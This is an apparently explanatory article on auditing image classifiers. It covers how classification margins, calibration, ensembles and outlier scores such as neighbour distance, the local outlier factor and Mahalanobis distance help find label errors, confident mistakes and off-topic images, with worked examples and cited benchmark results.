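# Auditing an image classifier with uncertainty margins, outlier scores and neighbour disagreement

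## What does an audit of an image classifier look for?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog and fox. It learns from a training set of images, each with a recorded label, which is the class someone assigned to the image and may be wrong. Auditors check the classifier's predictions, the recorded labels, or both. They can rarely check everything. The label review in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which covers a benchmark of scanned document pages, took seven annotators about two years. Auditors therefore rank the images by a score and check the highest-ranked ones first. Three kinds of score are common: the margin between the two highest class probabilities, outlier scores that rise for images unlike the rest of the data, and disagreement among the labels of an image's nearest neighbours.

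### From pixels to a prediction

All three scores use the same short chain of computation. The classifier trained in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) is typical. Its input is a 32-by-32-pixel colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles. A network with about 11 million adjustable weights turns the pixels into a feature vector, here a list of 512 numbers. The individual numbers may not mean anything to a person, but training tends to give images of the same class similar vectors. The distance between two vectors therefore roughly measures how similar the two images are in the network's representation.

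A last layer then computes one raw number per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features. The softmax function converts the logits z into class probabilities p:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The prediction is the class with the highest probability. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 58.3, and dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The prediction is cat, with a margin of about 0.89 over dog.

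The division forces the probabilities to sum to 1 whatever the image shows. A cat/dog/fox classifier has no output for "none of these", so its probabilities for the three animals sum to 1 even when the photograph shows a teapot. A class probability is also not the chance that the prediction is right. In Gogulapati's experiment, the top class had an average probability of 0.981 on 1,000 images held out from training, but the classifier got only 92.4% of them right. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a detector for UK mammals, reports a mean confidence between 0.95 and 0.99 for every species on the kind of images the detector trained on, and warns that "a detector can be confidently wrong".

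### What average accuracy leaves out

Gogulapati's classifier is right on 92.92% of 10,000 test images. It is right on 83.7% of cats and 97.1% of automobiles. Of its 708 errors, 133, or almost one in five, are dogs classified as cats or cats classified as dogs.

Breaking results down by class is easy, because the class is already in the data. Failures are harder to find when they affect groups that nobody recorded. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. Its accuracy on 22,281 test images was 0.87, but it found only 47% of the enlarged hearts. When the researchers split the images by known attributes such as age, race or the direction of the X-ray beam, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. When they used a clustering algorithm to form 15 groups from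 feature vectors and predictions, accuracy ranged more widely, from 0.61 to 0.92.

In the worst group, the model predicted an enlarged heart for nearly every image, so it correctly classified only 2% of the patients without the condition. This is partly a result of the clustering, which used the model's predictions and grouped together images with high predicted scores. The share of patients with the condition also varied between groups, from 8% to 61%, which by itself affects accuracy. Still, the 0.87 figure alone would not have revealed that this group existed.

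In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) named the problem hidden stratification and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. A failure region is a set of images that have something in common and on which the error rate is well above average. An audit aims to find these regions, as well as individual wrong labels and misplaced images.

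### With recorded labels and without

In a labelled dataset, reviewers can start with the images where the prediction conflicts with the recorded label. Either one may be wrong. As Guo (2026) points out in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a classifier is also marked wrong when the label is incorrect.

Wrong labels are common. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) reannotated the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the most widely used benchmark for classifiers, which has 1,000 classes. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed no object from any class. The number of labels judged incorrect also depends somewhat on who checks them. Guo compared this relabelling with an earlier one and counted 11.1% wrong labels under the new annotations and 15.7% under the old. The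 two agreed on whether the original label was right for 86% of images. A recorded label is therefore strong evidence about an image, but auditors who assume it is always correct will blame the model for some of the annotators' mistakes.

Images that arrive after the classifier has gone into use have no recorded label. For these images, the decision is whether to accept the classifier's prediction or send the image to a person. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) distinguishes an audit cost, when a person reviews a prediction that was right anyway, from an audit risk, when a wrong prediction passes without review. The margin and the outlier score work as before. Neighbour disagreement is less useful, because reviewers can compare the neighbours' labels only with the predicted class and not with a recorded label.

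Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that researchers should test a score meant to catch errors against the classifier's actual errors, rather than use unusual images as a stand-in for wrong predictions. They imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears and receives a picture of an ape from a breed missing in its training data. The image is arguably an outlier, but the classifier may well label it correctly as an ape. It can also misclassify an entirely ordinary image.

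### How to tell a good ranking from a bad one

In both settings, people have a review budget, which is the number of images they can inspect. A score is useful if it puts problems near the top of the list, and three numbers measure how well it does this.

If two out of ten images have a problem, the base rate is 20%, which is the share of problem images a reviewer would find on average by picking at random. If a score ranks the two problem images 1st and 6th, a reviewer with time for only the top two images finds one problem, so precision at 2 is 50%. AUROC measures the whole ranking. It is the chance that a random problem image ranks above a random sound one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In this example, there are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of a problem image and a sound one. The problem image in 1st place ranks above all eight sound images and the one in 6th place ranks above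 four, so the AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75.

If another score ranks the same two images 3rd and 4th, each outranks six sound images, so AUROC is again 12 out of 16. But precision at 2 is zero, so the reviewer with time for two images finds neither of the faulty ones.

In Gogulapati's experiment, the problems to find are the classifier's errors, and a lower top probability makes an image more suspect. This score had an AUROC of 0.923. The 1,000 images with the lowest top probability included 425 of the 708 errors, a precision of 42.5% against a base rate of 7.08%. The 5,000 images with the highest top probability included 8 errors.

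In real rankings too, a method with a lower AUROC can have higher precision among its top-ranked images. For *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) had medical crowd workers check a collection of 16,577 photographs of skin conditions, of which 4% turned out not to belong there. SelfClean, a method designed for cleaning datasets, ranked these with an AUROC of only 0.67, below the 0.76 to 0.77 of several general-purpose anomaly detectors. Yet 52 of its top 100 images did not belong in the collection, more than for any competing method. For wrong labels in the same collection, no method found more than 35 in its top 100. Since 32% of the images were mislabelled, reviewers could have done about as well by picking images at random.

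### Five images

A flag is a high place in one of these rankings. It may indicate a borderline case, a label error, an atypical or off-topic image, or a confident error. The invented example below has one of each, plus an ordinary image for comparison. The classifier has three classes, and an outlier score of 1 is normal.

| Image | Class probabilities (cat, dog, fox) | Recorded label | Labels of the ten nearest training images | Outlier score | What the image really shows |
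|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | cat | 10 cat | 1.0 | an ordinary cat |
| B | 0.48, 0.46, 0.06 | dog | 5 cat, 5 dog | 1.1 | a dog that resembles a cat |
| C | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | fox | 10 cat | 1.0 | a cat labelled fox by mistake |
| D | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | cat | 6 cat, 2 dog, 2 fox | 3.2 | a plush toy |
| E | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | fox | 10 cat | 1.0 | a real fox in a living room |

Image B is the borderline case. The classifier predicts cat by a margin of 0.02, and the neighbours split evenly. The prediction is wrong, but the classifier could have predicted dog for a slightly different photograph of the same animal. *OODBench* (2026) gives dogs and wolves as a typical pair for such images. Borderline images belong in the data, and their labels can be correct.

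Image D, a plush toy, stands out by its outlier score, but it is less obvious what to do about it. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) separates atypical images, which are rare but valid, from outliers, which come from a different source. An auditor may want to collect more atypical images, whereas outliers are candidates for removal. An X-ray or a presentation slide among the skin photographs of Gröger and colleagues is clearly off-topic, but a plush toy is harder to judge. Volkov and colleagues had the same difficulty with toy guns, so they kept the class of the imitated object and marked the toy as a "rendition". Under that rule, D is an atypical cat. In a dataset for counting live animals, it would be off-topic and its label would be wrong.

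The kinds of problem can overlap, and off-topic images are often hard to detect. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) went through the ImageNet images that the reannotation had left without a class and identified 655 whose subject lies outside all 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, but is labelled "electric ray". They set each outlier detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of the images that do belong to the classes. At that setting, every combination of classifier and detector also accepted at least 51% of the 655 off-topic images.

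Image C has a label error. It is recorded as a fox, but the classifier gives cat a probability of 0.96 and all ten neighbours are cats. *Out-of-Bag Anomaly Detection* (Klevak, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes the same pattern in tables of house sales. The models' predictions differ from one another for a true outlier, but for a townhouse entered as a single-family house, they agree with one another and differ from the record.

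The pattern depends on wrong labels being the exception. In the document pages studied in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, labelling mistakes were common and followed consistent patterns, so models learned them and gave the wrong class a high probability. A standard method for detecting label errors found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. If annotators had labelled hundreds of cats like C as "fox", the classifier might well predict fox for C, and its prediction would no longer conflict with the label.

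Image E is a confident error, meaning a wrong prediction with a high class probability. The animal is a fox, and the label is right. Perhaps the sofa and the carpet moved the image's feature vector close to those of house cats.

C and E have the same class probabilities, recorded labels, neighbours and outlier scores, so any formula that uses only these columns gives both the same value. But C needs a new label, while E should keep its label and be counted as a model error. A script that replaced recorded labels with confident predictions would correct C's label but make E's wrong, so someone has to look at the images to tell the two cases apart. Similarly, the coders in *The record is part of the task* (2026), an audit of text classifiers for maintenance and safety reports, read the description, the recorded label and the prediction together before deciding whether the model had erred, the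 record was inconsistent, or the case fitted none of the classes.

If C and E were new images without recorded labels, neither would stand out. Each has a margin of 0.93, ten cats as neighbours and a normal outlier score, much like the ordinary cat in A. A reviewer who trusted those numbers would accept both predictions, although only the one for C is correct.

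## What does a small margin between the top two classes show?

Of the five invented images, only B, the dog that resembles a cat, has a small margin. To compute it, sort an image's class probabilities from highest to lowest and call the first two p₁ and p₂:

margin = p₁ − p₂

Two related measures use the same probabilities. One is the top probability, p₁ by itself. The other is the entropy, which adds up a term for every class k:

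H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy is 0 when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. For three classes, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats (the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms). A small margin, a low top probability and a high entropy all indicate an uncertain prediction. The table gives these three measures for images A, B and E and for two new examples, F and G.

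| Image | Class probabilities (cat, dog, fox) | Top probability | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, an ordinary cat | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| E, a fox in a living room | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| B, a dog that resembles a cat | 0.48, 0.46, 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| F | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| G | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.04 |

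All three measures rank A as the most certain, then E, then B. With only two classes, their rankings would always match. The second probability would be 1 − p₁, so the margin would be 2p₁ − 1, and the entropy would fall steadily as p₁ rose from 0.5 to 1.

With three classes, the margin and the entropy can disagree about which prediction is less certain, as F and G show. Both have the same top probability. F is less certain by the margin, because the probability of dog is within 0.01 of the top one, but G is less certain by the entropy, because half of its probability is spread over two other classes.

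One argument for using the top probability to find errors is that, if the class probabilities are right, the chance that a prediction is wrong is 1 − p₁, however the rest is divided among the losing classes. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) prove in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that setting images aside in order of expected loss, highest first, gives the lowest average loss on the images that remain. When every error counts the same, this order is the same as ranking the images by 1 − p₁. In a test on tabular records of forest land, the error rate on the remaining records, averaged over all cut-offs, was 0.204 with the top probability and 0.234 with entropy.

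The difference is smaller on images. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) took four networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained a new last layer for each of four image datasets. Over 48 runs, the AUROC for finding errors was 0.876 for the top probability, 0.874 for the gap between the top two logits and 0.870 for entropy.

### Close to a decision boundary

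Because each logit is a weighted sum of the features, the feature vectors with equal logits for cat and dog form a flat surface. Where those two logits are also the highest, this surface is the decision boundary: cat wins on one side and dog on the other. If w stands for the list of weights of a class, the distance from an image's feature vector to the surface is

distance = |z_cat − z_dog| / ‖w_cat − w_dog‖

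The gap between the top two logits equals ln(p₁/p₂). It is 0.04 for image B and 3.47 for image E, so B lies much closer to its boundary. With many classes, the margin can also be small because every probability is low. An image whose top two probabilities are 0.05 and 0.02 has a margin of only 0.03, but its logit gap is 0.92.

A small alteration to an image can change a prediction near the boundary. If a slight rotation changes the prediction from cat to dog, the fall in the cat logit plus the rise in the dog logit must be at least as large as the original gap between them. Kalita and Singh prove this for any classifier and any alteration. For B, a combined shift of about 0.04 is enough to change the prediction.

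They also tried six mild alterations, including a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and JPEG compression. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression alone changed 21.7% of the predictions. But among images with similar logit gaps, the logits of misclassified images changed hardly more than those of correctly classified ones (AUROC 0.515). Altering the images therefore added little to the logit gap as a way to detect errors.

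A stable prediction can also be wrong. On retinal scans, the same networks kept their predictions under 91% to 93% of the alterations but classified only 62% to 65% of the images correctly.

### When the picture itself is ambiguous

A small margin can be correct when an image is ambiguous. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) use a dataset of computer-drawn circles and ellipses in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty estimates. Some of the drawings lie partway between the two shapes. A good classifier should give both classes about the same probability for a drawing that is halfway between them.

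Photographs can be ambiguous too. CIFAR-10H, another dataset in the package, has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If 26 people label a blurry animal "cat" and 25 label it "dog", a classifier whose probabilities match those proportions has a margin of about 0.02, and more training would not resolve the ambiguity in the image.

But a small margin can also come from a lack of training examples. Image B may clearly show a dog, but of a breed that is rare in the training set. Training on more photographs of that breed could move the boundary and widen the margin. The margin is the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to look at the picture to tell them apart.

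### Overconfidence and calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 80% of its predictions with a top probability of 0.8 should be correct. If fewer are correct, the classifier is overconfident. Gogulapati's classifier was overconfident by almost six percentage points on the held-out images.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the predictions by top probability into bins, often 15. In each bin they take the absolute difference between the average top probability and the share of correct predictions. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of images.

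Many classifiers are overconfident, but auditors can't assume that all of them are. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that newer networks such as ConvNeXt tend to be underconfident, even on images very different from the training data.

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. It divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With T = 2, the earlier logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10 instead of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The prediction is still cat, because dividing by T never changes which logit is highest. Researchers choose the T that makes the recorded labels of a held-out set most probable. Label errors in that set tend to push T up, because each confident prediction that conflicts with its label adds a large penalty.

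*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites an earlier study of cervical cell images by the same researchers. In that study, temperature scaling cut the classifiers' expected calibration error by 85% to 95% without changing how well they told the classes apart.

A classifier can rank its errors well and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose four predictions have top probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and only the last is wrong. The average top probability is 0.975 but the accuracy is 75%, so calibration is poor. The error still has the lowest top probability, so the AUROC is 1. Conversely, a classifier that is right on 93% of images and gives every prediction a top probability of 0.93 is calibrated on average, but its scores are useless for finding errors because they are all equal.

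Temperature scaling can change the ranking by top probability when there are more than two classes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) attributes this to the softmax being non-linear. For example, images F and G both have a top probability of 0.50. With T = 2, these probabilities become 0.47 and 0.41, so F ranks higher. With T = 0.5, they become 0.51 and 0.67, so G ranks higher. The ranking by logit gap stays the same because temperature scaling divides every gap by T.

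In practice the effect is usually small. In Kalita and Singh's 48 runs, the average AUROC of the top probability was 0.876 both before and after scaling. Vector scaling, which fits a separate factor and offset for each class, is riskier. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, it consistently makes error ranking worse.

### What several models add

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. It averages their class probabilities to make its prediction. Averaging cancels some of the individual networks' mistakes, and the differences between the networks give information that a single network lacks.

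Suppose two networks classify two images as cat or dog. For the first image, both give 0.50 for each class. For the second, one gives 0.99 for cat and the other gives 0.99 for dog. Averaging the two networks' probabilities gives 0.50 for each class on both images, with a margin of 0 and an entropy of 0.69 nats, even though the networks give identical probabilities for the first image and nearly opposite ones for the second.

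A standard formula separates the two cases. For M members with probabilities p⁽ᵐ⁾ and average p̄,

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(p⁽ᵐ⁾ ‖ p̄)

The first term is the average entropy of the members and estimates ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, also known as mutual information, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far each member's probabilities are from the average. It estimates lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. The first image has 0.69 nats of ambiguity and no disagreement, while the second image has 0.06 nats of ambiguity and 0.64 of disagreement. More training images might help with the second image but probably not with the first.

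The disagreement term, mutual information, is a poor choice on its own for finding ordinary errors, because ambiguous images cause errors too. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) finds that the top probability works better than mutual information on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, but this result comes from a single run.

An ensemble takes more computing time than a single network. In the *probly* experiments, one network took about three hours to train on ImageNet and an ensemble took about 25. Each image also has to pass through all ten members of the ensemble.

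Ensembles whose members share most of their weights use fewer computing resources, but they can lose the benefit of ensembling. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested one such design on CIFAR-10 and found that it behaved more like a single network than a true ensemble. Full ensembles had the best accuracy and calibration.

### Do costlier estimates find more errors?

On ordinary test images, other uncertainty methods improve little on one pass through one network. For *probly*, Hofman and colleagues compared a single ResNet-50, a standard image network, with 23 alternatives on ImageNet, using three runs each. They discarded the most uncertain predictions first, measured accuracy on the rest and averaged it over all cut-offs. The single network scored 0.927 and an ensemble of ten scored 0.935. Dropout, which repeats the prediction 100 times while randomly switching off parts of the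 network, scored 0.921. Only six of the 23 alternatives beat the single network. On CIFAR-10, the single network scored 0.993 and the ensemble 0.997.

Even these gains may overstate how much better an ensemble ranks errors, because ensembles usually make fewer errors, which raises the score even if the ranking is no better. Temperature scaling changes no predictions, so the drop in its ImageNet score to 0.914 probably reflects a worse ranking. The effect of scaling is therefore not always negligible.

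AUROC is better for measuring the ranking separately from the accuracy. Kalita and Singh trained five last layers on top of one shared network and found an AUROC of 0.854 for the group and 0.851 for a single layer. This is a weak test of ensembles, since the five members used the same features. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) compares an ensemble of five separate networks with a specially designed single network that needs only one pass. On CIFAR-10, the area under the precision-recall curve for telling right predictions from wrong ones was 99.32% for the ensemble and 99.18% for the single network.

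Repeated dropout passes did not help calibration much either. In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) tested the same CIFAR-10 classifier with dropout on and off at test time, using three random seeds. The calibration error was 0.0244 with repeated passes and 0.0253 with a single pass, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did not test whether the extra passes improved the ranking of errors.

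Testing several altered copies of each image gave mixed results. Kalita and Singh calculated a consistency score from how stable the prediction and its top probability were under their six alterations. The score's AUROC was 0.819, below the 0.876 of the top probability from a single pass, even though it needs seven passes per image and took 8 to 15 times as long. Averaging the probabilities over flipped and slightly shifted copies worked better. It raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 for 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, but made no difference for another set of 13 networks.

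Extra computation helps more when images differ from the training data. In the *probly* benchmark, the single network separated ImageNet test images from clearly unrelated ones with an AUROC of 0.779, and the ensemble did so with 0.820. Temperature scaling reached 0.803 with only one pass.

Noisy images are another such case. When Kalita and Singh tested the 14 CIFAR-10 networks on images with added noise, the average top probability exceeded the accuracy by 0.38, and the consistency score beat the logit gap by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. A score based on blurring alone did best, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the gap. Blurring removes part of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise. On images that were already blurred, the consistency score was about 0.04 worse than the gap.

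## How is an image scored as an outlier?

An outlier score uses an image's feature vector, from which the last layer computes the class probabilities. The margin, the top probability and the entropy depend only on those probabilities. The auditor first runs a set of reference images, usually the training set, through a network and stores their feature vectors. The score measures how far a new image's vector lies from the stored ones, or how sparsely they surround it. To score the training images, the auditor leaves each image out of its own list of neighbours, because its distance to itself is zero.

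### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

The simplest score is the distance from an image's feature vector v to the k-th closest reference vector, v₍ₖ₎:

rₖ(v) = ‖v − v₍ₖ₎‖

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. A ball of radius rₖ around v contains k of the n reference vectors, so the density there is roughly k/n divided by the volume of the ball. A larger radius means a sparser region.

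With k = 1, a single odd training image can make similar images look normal. For example, a plush toy would get a low score if the training set contained one other plush toy. A larger k prevents this, but k has to suit the size of the reference set. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet. They also tested how well the distance separates ImageNet images from images in other datasets that show none of the ImageNet classes. When they kept a random 1% of the reference vectors and lowered k to 10, the AUROC fell only from 0.909 to 0.906.

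### The local outlier factor

The neighbour distance can be misleading when some classes are more varied than others. Suppose each feature vector is a single number and nine images have the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 3.0, 10, 12, 14 and 16. The first four form a tight group and the last four a loose one, while 3.0 belongs to neither. With k = 2, the neighbour distance of 3.0 is 1.8, because its second-closest neighbour is 1.2. The distance is 4.0 for 10 and 16, and 2.0 for 12 and 14. The stray point therefore ranks only fifth, behind every member of the loose group.

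Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000), in *LOF*, solve this by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Their local outlier factor takes four steps:

1. For each point o, find its k-distance, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour.
2. For a point p and each of its k nearest neighbours o, take the reachability distance: reachₖ(p, o) = max{k-distance(o), d(p, o)}.
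3. Average the reachability distances from p to its neighbours. The local density of p is 1 divided by this average.
4. Divide each neighbour's local density by the local density of p. The average of these ratios is the local outlier factor of p.

The maximum in step 2 gives all points very close to o the same reachability distance, which smooths out chance differences between small distances.

The neighbours of 3.0 are 1.3 and 1.2, at distances of 1.7 and 1.8. Both distances exceed the neighbours' own k-distances, so they are also the reachability distances. Their average is 1.75, which gives a density of 0.57. For 1.3, the reachability distances are 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.15 and give a density of 6.67. The density of 1.2 is also 6.67. The local outlier factor of 3.0 is therefore 6.67/0.57, or about 11.7.

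| Points | k-distance | Average reachability distance | Local density | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 6.67 | 1 |
| 1.1 and 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 6.67 | 1 |
| 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.75 | 0.57 | 11.7 |
| 10 and 16 | 4.0 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 12 and 14 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 1 |

The loose group has the same layout as the tight one, but its distances are 20 times larger, so its densities are 20 times lower. This factor cancels when the formula divides one density by another. A class of varied photographs therefore doesn't get high scores merely for being spread out. The outlier scores in the earlier table of five images use the same scale, where 1 is normal and the plush toy has 3.2.

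A k of 2 is convenient for calculating by hand but too small in practice. Breunig and colleagues recommend at least 10, because with fewer neighbours, uniformly scattered points can score well above 1. The choice of k also determines how large a group must be to count as normal. If a dataset of skin photographs contains 30 similar presentation slides and k is 20, each slide's neighbours can all be other slides, giving it a score close to 1. With k = 40, some of the neighbours have to be skin photographs, and the slides may score higher. Breunig and colleagues therefore suggest trying a range of values and ranking each point by its highest score. Exact duplicates must be handled separately, because an image with k or more identical copies has an infinite local density.

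On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.935 for the local outlier factor and 0.979 for the plain neighbour distance, using the same feature vectors. This setting may not suit a local score, which corrects for differences in spread. The classes were equally large and the training method pulled images of the same class close together, so their spreads may have differed little.

### Mahalanobis distance to a class mean

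The third score summarises each class by the mean of its feature vectors, μ_c. It also uses a covariance matrix S, which describes how vectors typically scatter around their class mean. With N training images, where image i has feature vector vᵢ and recorded label yᵢ:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ (vᵢ − μ_yᵢ)(vᵢ − μ_yᵢ)ᵀ

d²(v, c) = (v − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (v − μ_c)

The outlier score is the smallest d² over all classes. Multiplying by the inverse of S gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An image that is 1 away from the mean in only the first feature has a d² of 1, while an image that is 1 away in only the second has a d² of 100.

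All classes share one matrix because there is rarely enough data to estimate one for each class. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, but ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, and a matrix estimated from fewer images than features has no inverse. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains that pooling the classes multiplies the number of images available for the estimate by the number of classes.

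With this method, a class with more scatter than the others gets too many high scores, a problem the local outlier factor avoids. The class means also depend on the recorded labels, so systematic label errors can shift them. The other two scores don't need labels.

### The length of the feature vector

Differences in length between feature vectors can distort these distances. Two vectors that point in the same direction but have lengths of 5 and 10 are 5 apart. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles are only 1.4 apart, although their directions are unrelated. Dividing each vector by its length, called normalising, changes the first distance to 0 and leaves the second at 1.4.

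Sun and colleagues found normalisation essential for the neighbour distance. They set a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images and measured the share of outside images it also accepted. Normalising reduced this share by 61 percentage points. In their network, ImageNet images had longer vectors than outside images, so without normalisation they were far even from one another.

In other networks, vector length distorts the Mahalanobis distance. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined a network in which images with long vectors got high outlier scores whether or not they belonged to ImageNet. Images with short vectors, which can include plain black or single-colour pictures, passed as normal. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet test images, the 5% wrongly rejected came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes, compared with 728 after normalisation.

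Müller and Hein then tested 44 networks trained on ImageNet. At the same kind of threshold, the Mahalanobis score accepted an average of 42.5% of outside images without normalisation and 34.9% with it. Normalisation helped in 41 of the 44 networks. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) points out that the normalised score also has no settings to tune, which makes it easy to apply.

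### Hubs and small reference sets

Feature vectors with hundreds of numbers can cause another problem, called hubness, where a few vectors are near neighbours of very many others. Suppose an image has 512 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared distance from a given vector v to all the others is then ‖v‖² + 512. For a typical vector, ‖v‖² is about 512, so the average is 1,024. For a vector closer to the centre, with ‖v‖² = 448, the average is 960. The squared distances from that vector have a standard deviation of only about 53, so a difference of 64 is enough to put it among the nearest neighbours of a large part of the dataset. An outside image may lie close to such a hub and therefore look more normal than it should.

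In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) attribute a failure of the neighbour distance to hubness. They compared outlier scores on five networks, two trained on CIFAR-100 and three on ImageNet. The ViT and the Swin are transformers, a newer design than the other three. The table gives the AUROC for separating test images from outside images, averaged over eight outside datasets.

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | Swin, ImageNet |
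|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.782 | 0.744 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 |
| k-th neighbour distance | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.663 | 0.775 | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 |
| CORE | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 |

On the ViT, the neighbour distance did worse than guessing, so outside images tended to lie closer to the reference images than genuine test images did. Hubness may not fully explain this. The ImageNet scores used only 1% of the training data, or about 13 images per class. If k was larger than 13, the k-th neighbour could not come from the same class, which is why Sun and colleagues lowered k along with the size of the reference set. With the full training set, the AUROC of the neighbour distance on the ViT rose to 0.778, but with 10% of the data it was 0.370, even lower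 than with 1%.

The last row is the researchers' own method. CORE splits the feature vector into two parts. With w as the list of weights for the predicted class, the part that determines that class's logit (apart from a constant) is

v∥ = (v·w / ‖w‖²) w

and the remainder is v⊥ = v − v∥. For training images of the same class, the remainders tend to point in a similar direction. CORE measures how closely a new image's remainder matches the average direction for its predicted class. It then adds a confidence score, ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), calculated from the logits z, after putting both numbers on the same scale. An image can therefore look suspicious either because its logits are low or because the rest of its feature vector is unusual for the class. CORE had the best average of the 17 scores tested, but on the two CIFAR-100 networks a sum of Mahalanobis and neighbour distances did better, with AUROCs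 of 0.877 and 0.851.

Unusual training images can also distort the neighbour distance. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that some training vectors lie far from the centre of the data and closer to certain outside images than to genuine ones. When they limited each feature of the stored vectors to its usual range, the share of outside images from a dataset of plants and animals that were accepted using the neighbour distance fell by 5.65 percentage points. In an audit of a training set, off-topic images already in the reference set could cause the same problem.

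### Whose feature vectors?

An auditor can take feature vectors from the audited classifier or from a separately trained network. The choice matters most when all the training images come from one domain, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs. Features that distinguish a tissue slide from a street scene don't help a classifier tell one type of tissue from another, so training does little to preserve them.

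Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measured this loss on eight single-domain datasets. In six of them, the feature vectors varied mainly in about as many directions as there were classes, although each vector had 2,048 numbers. The researchers then used the Mahalanobis score to detect images from other domains and images from same-domain classes they had withheld from training. One of the networks was DINOv2, which learned general visual features from a large, varied collection of unlabelled images.

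| Source of the feature vectors | AUROC, other domains | AUROC, withheld classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on the dataset | 0.912 | 0.724 |
| DINOv2, unchanged | 0.996 | 0.623 |
| DINOv2, trained further on the dataset | 0.914 | 0.727 |
| ResNet-50 trained to keep some DINOv2 features | 0.956 | 0.776 |

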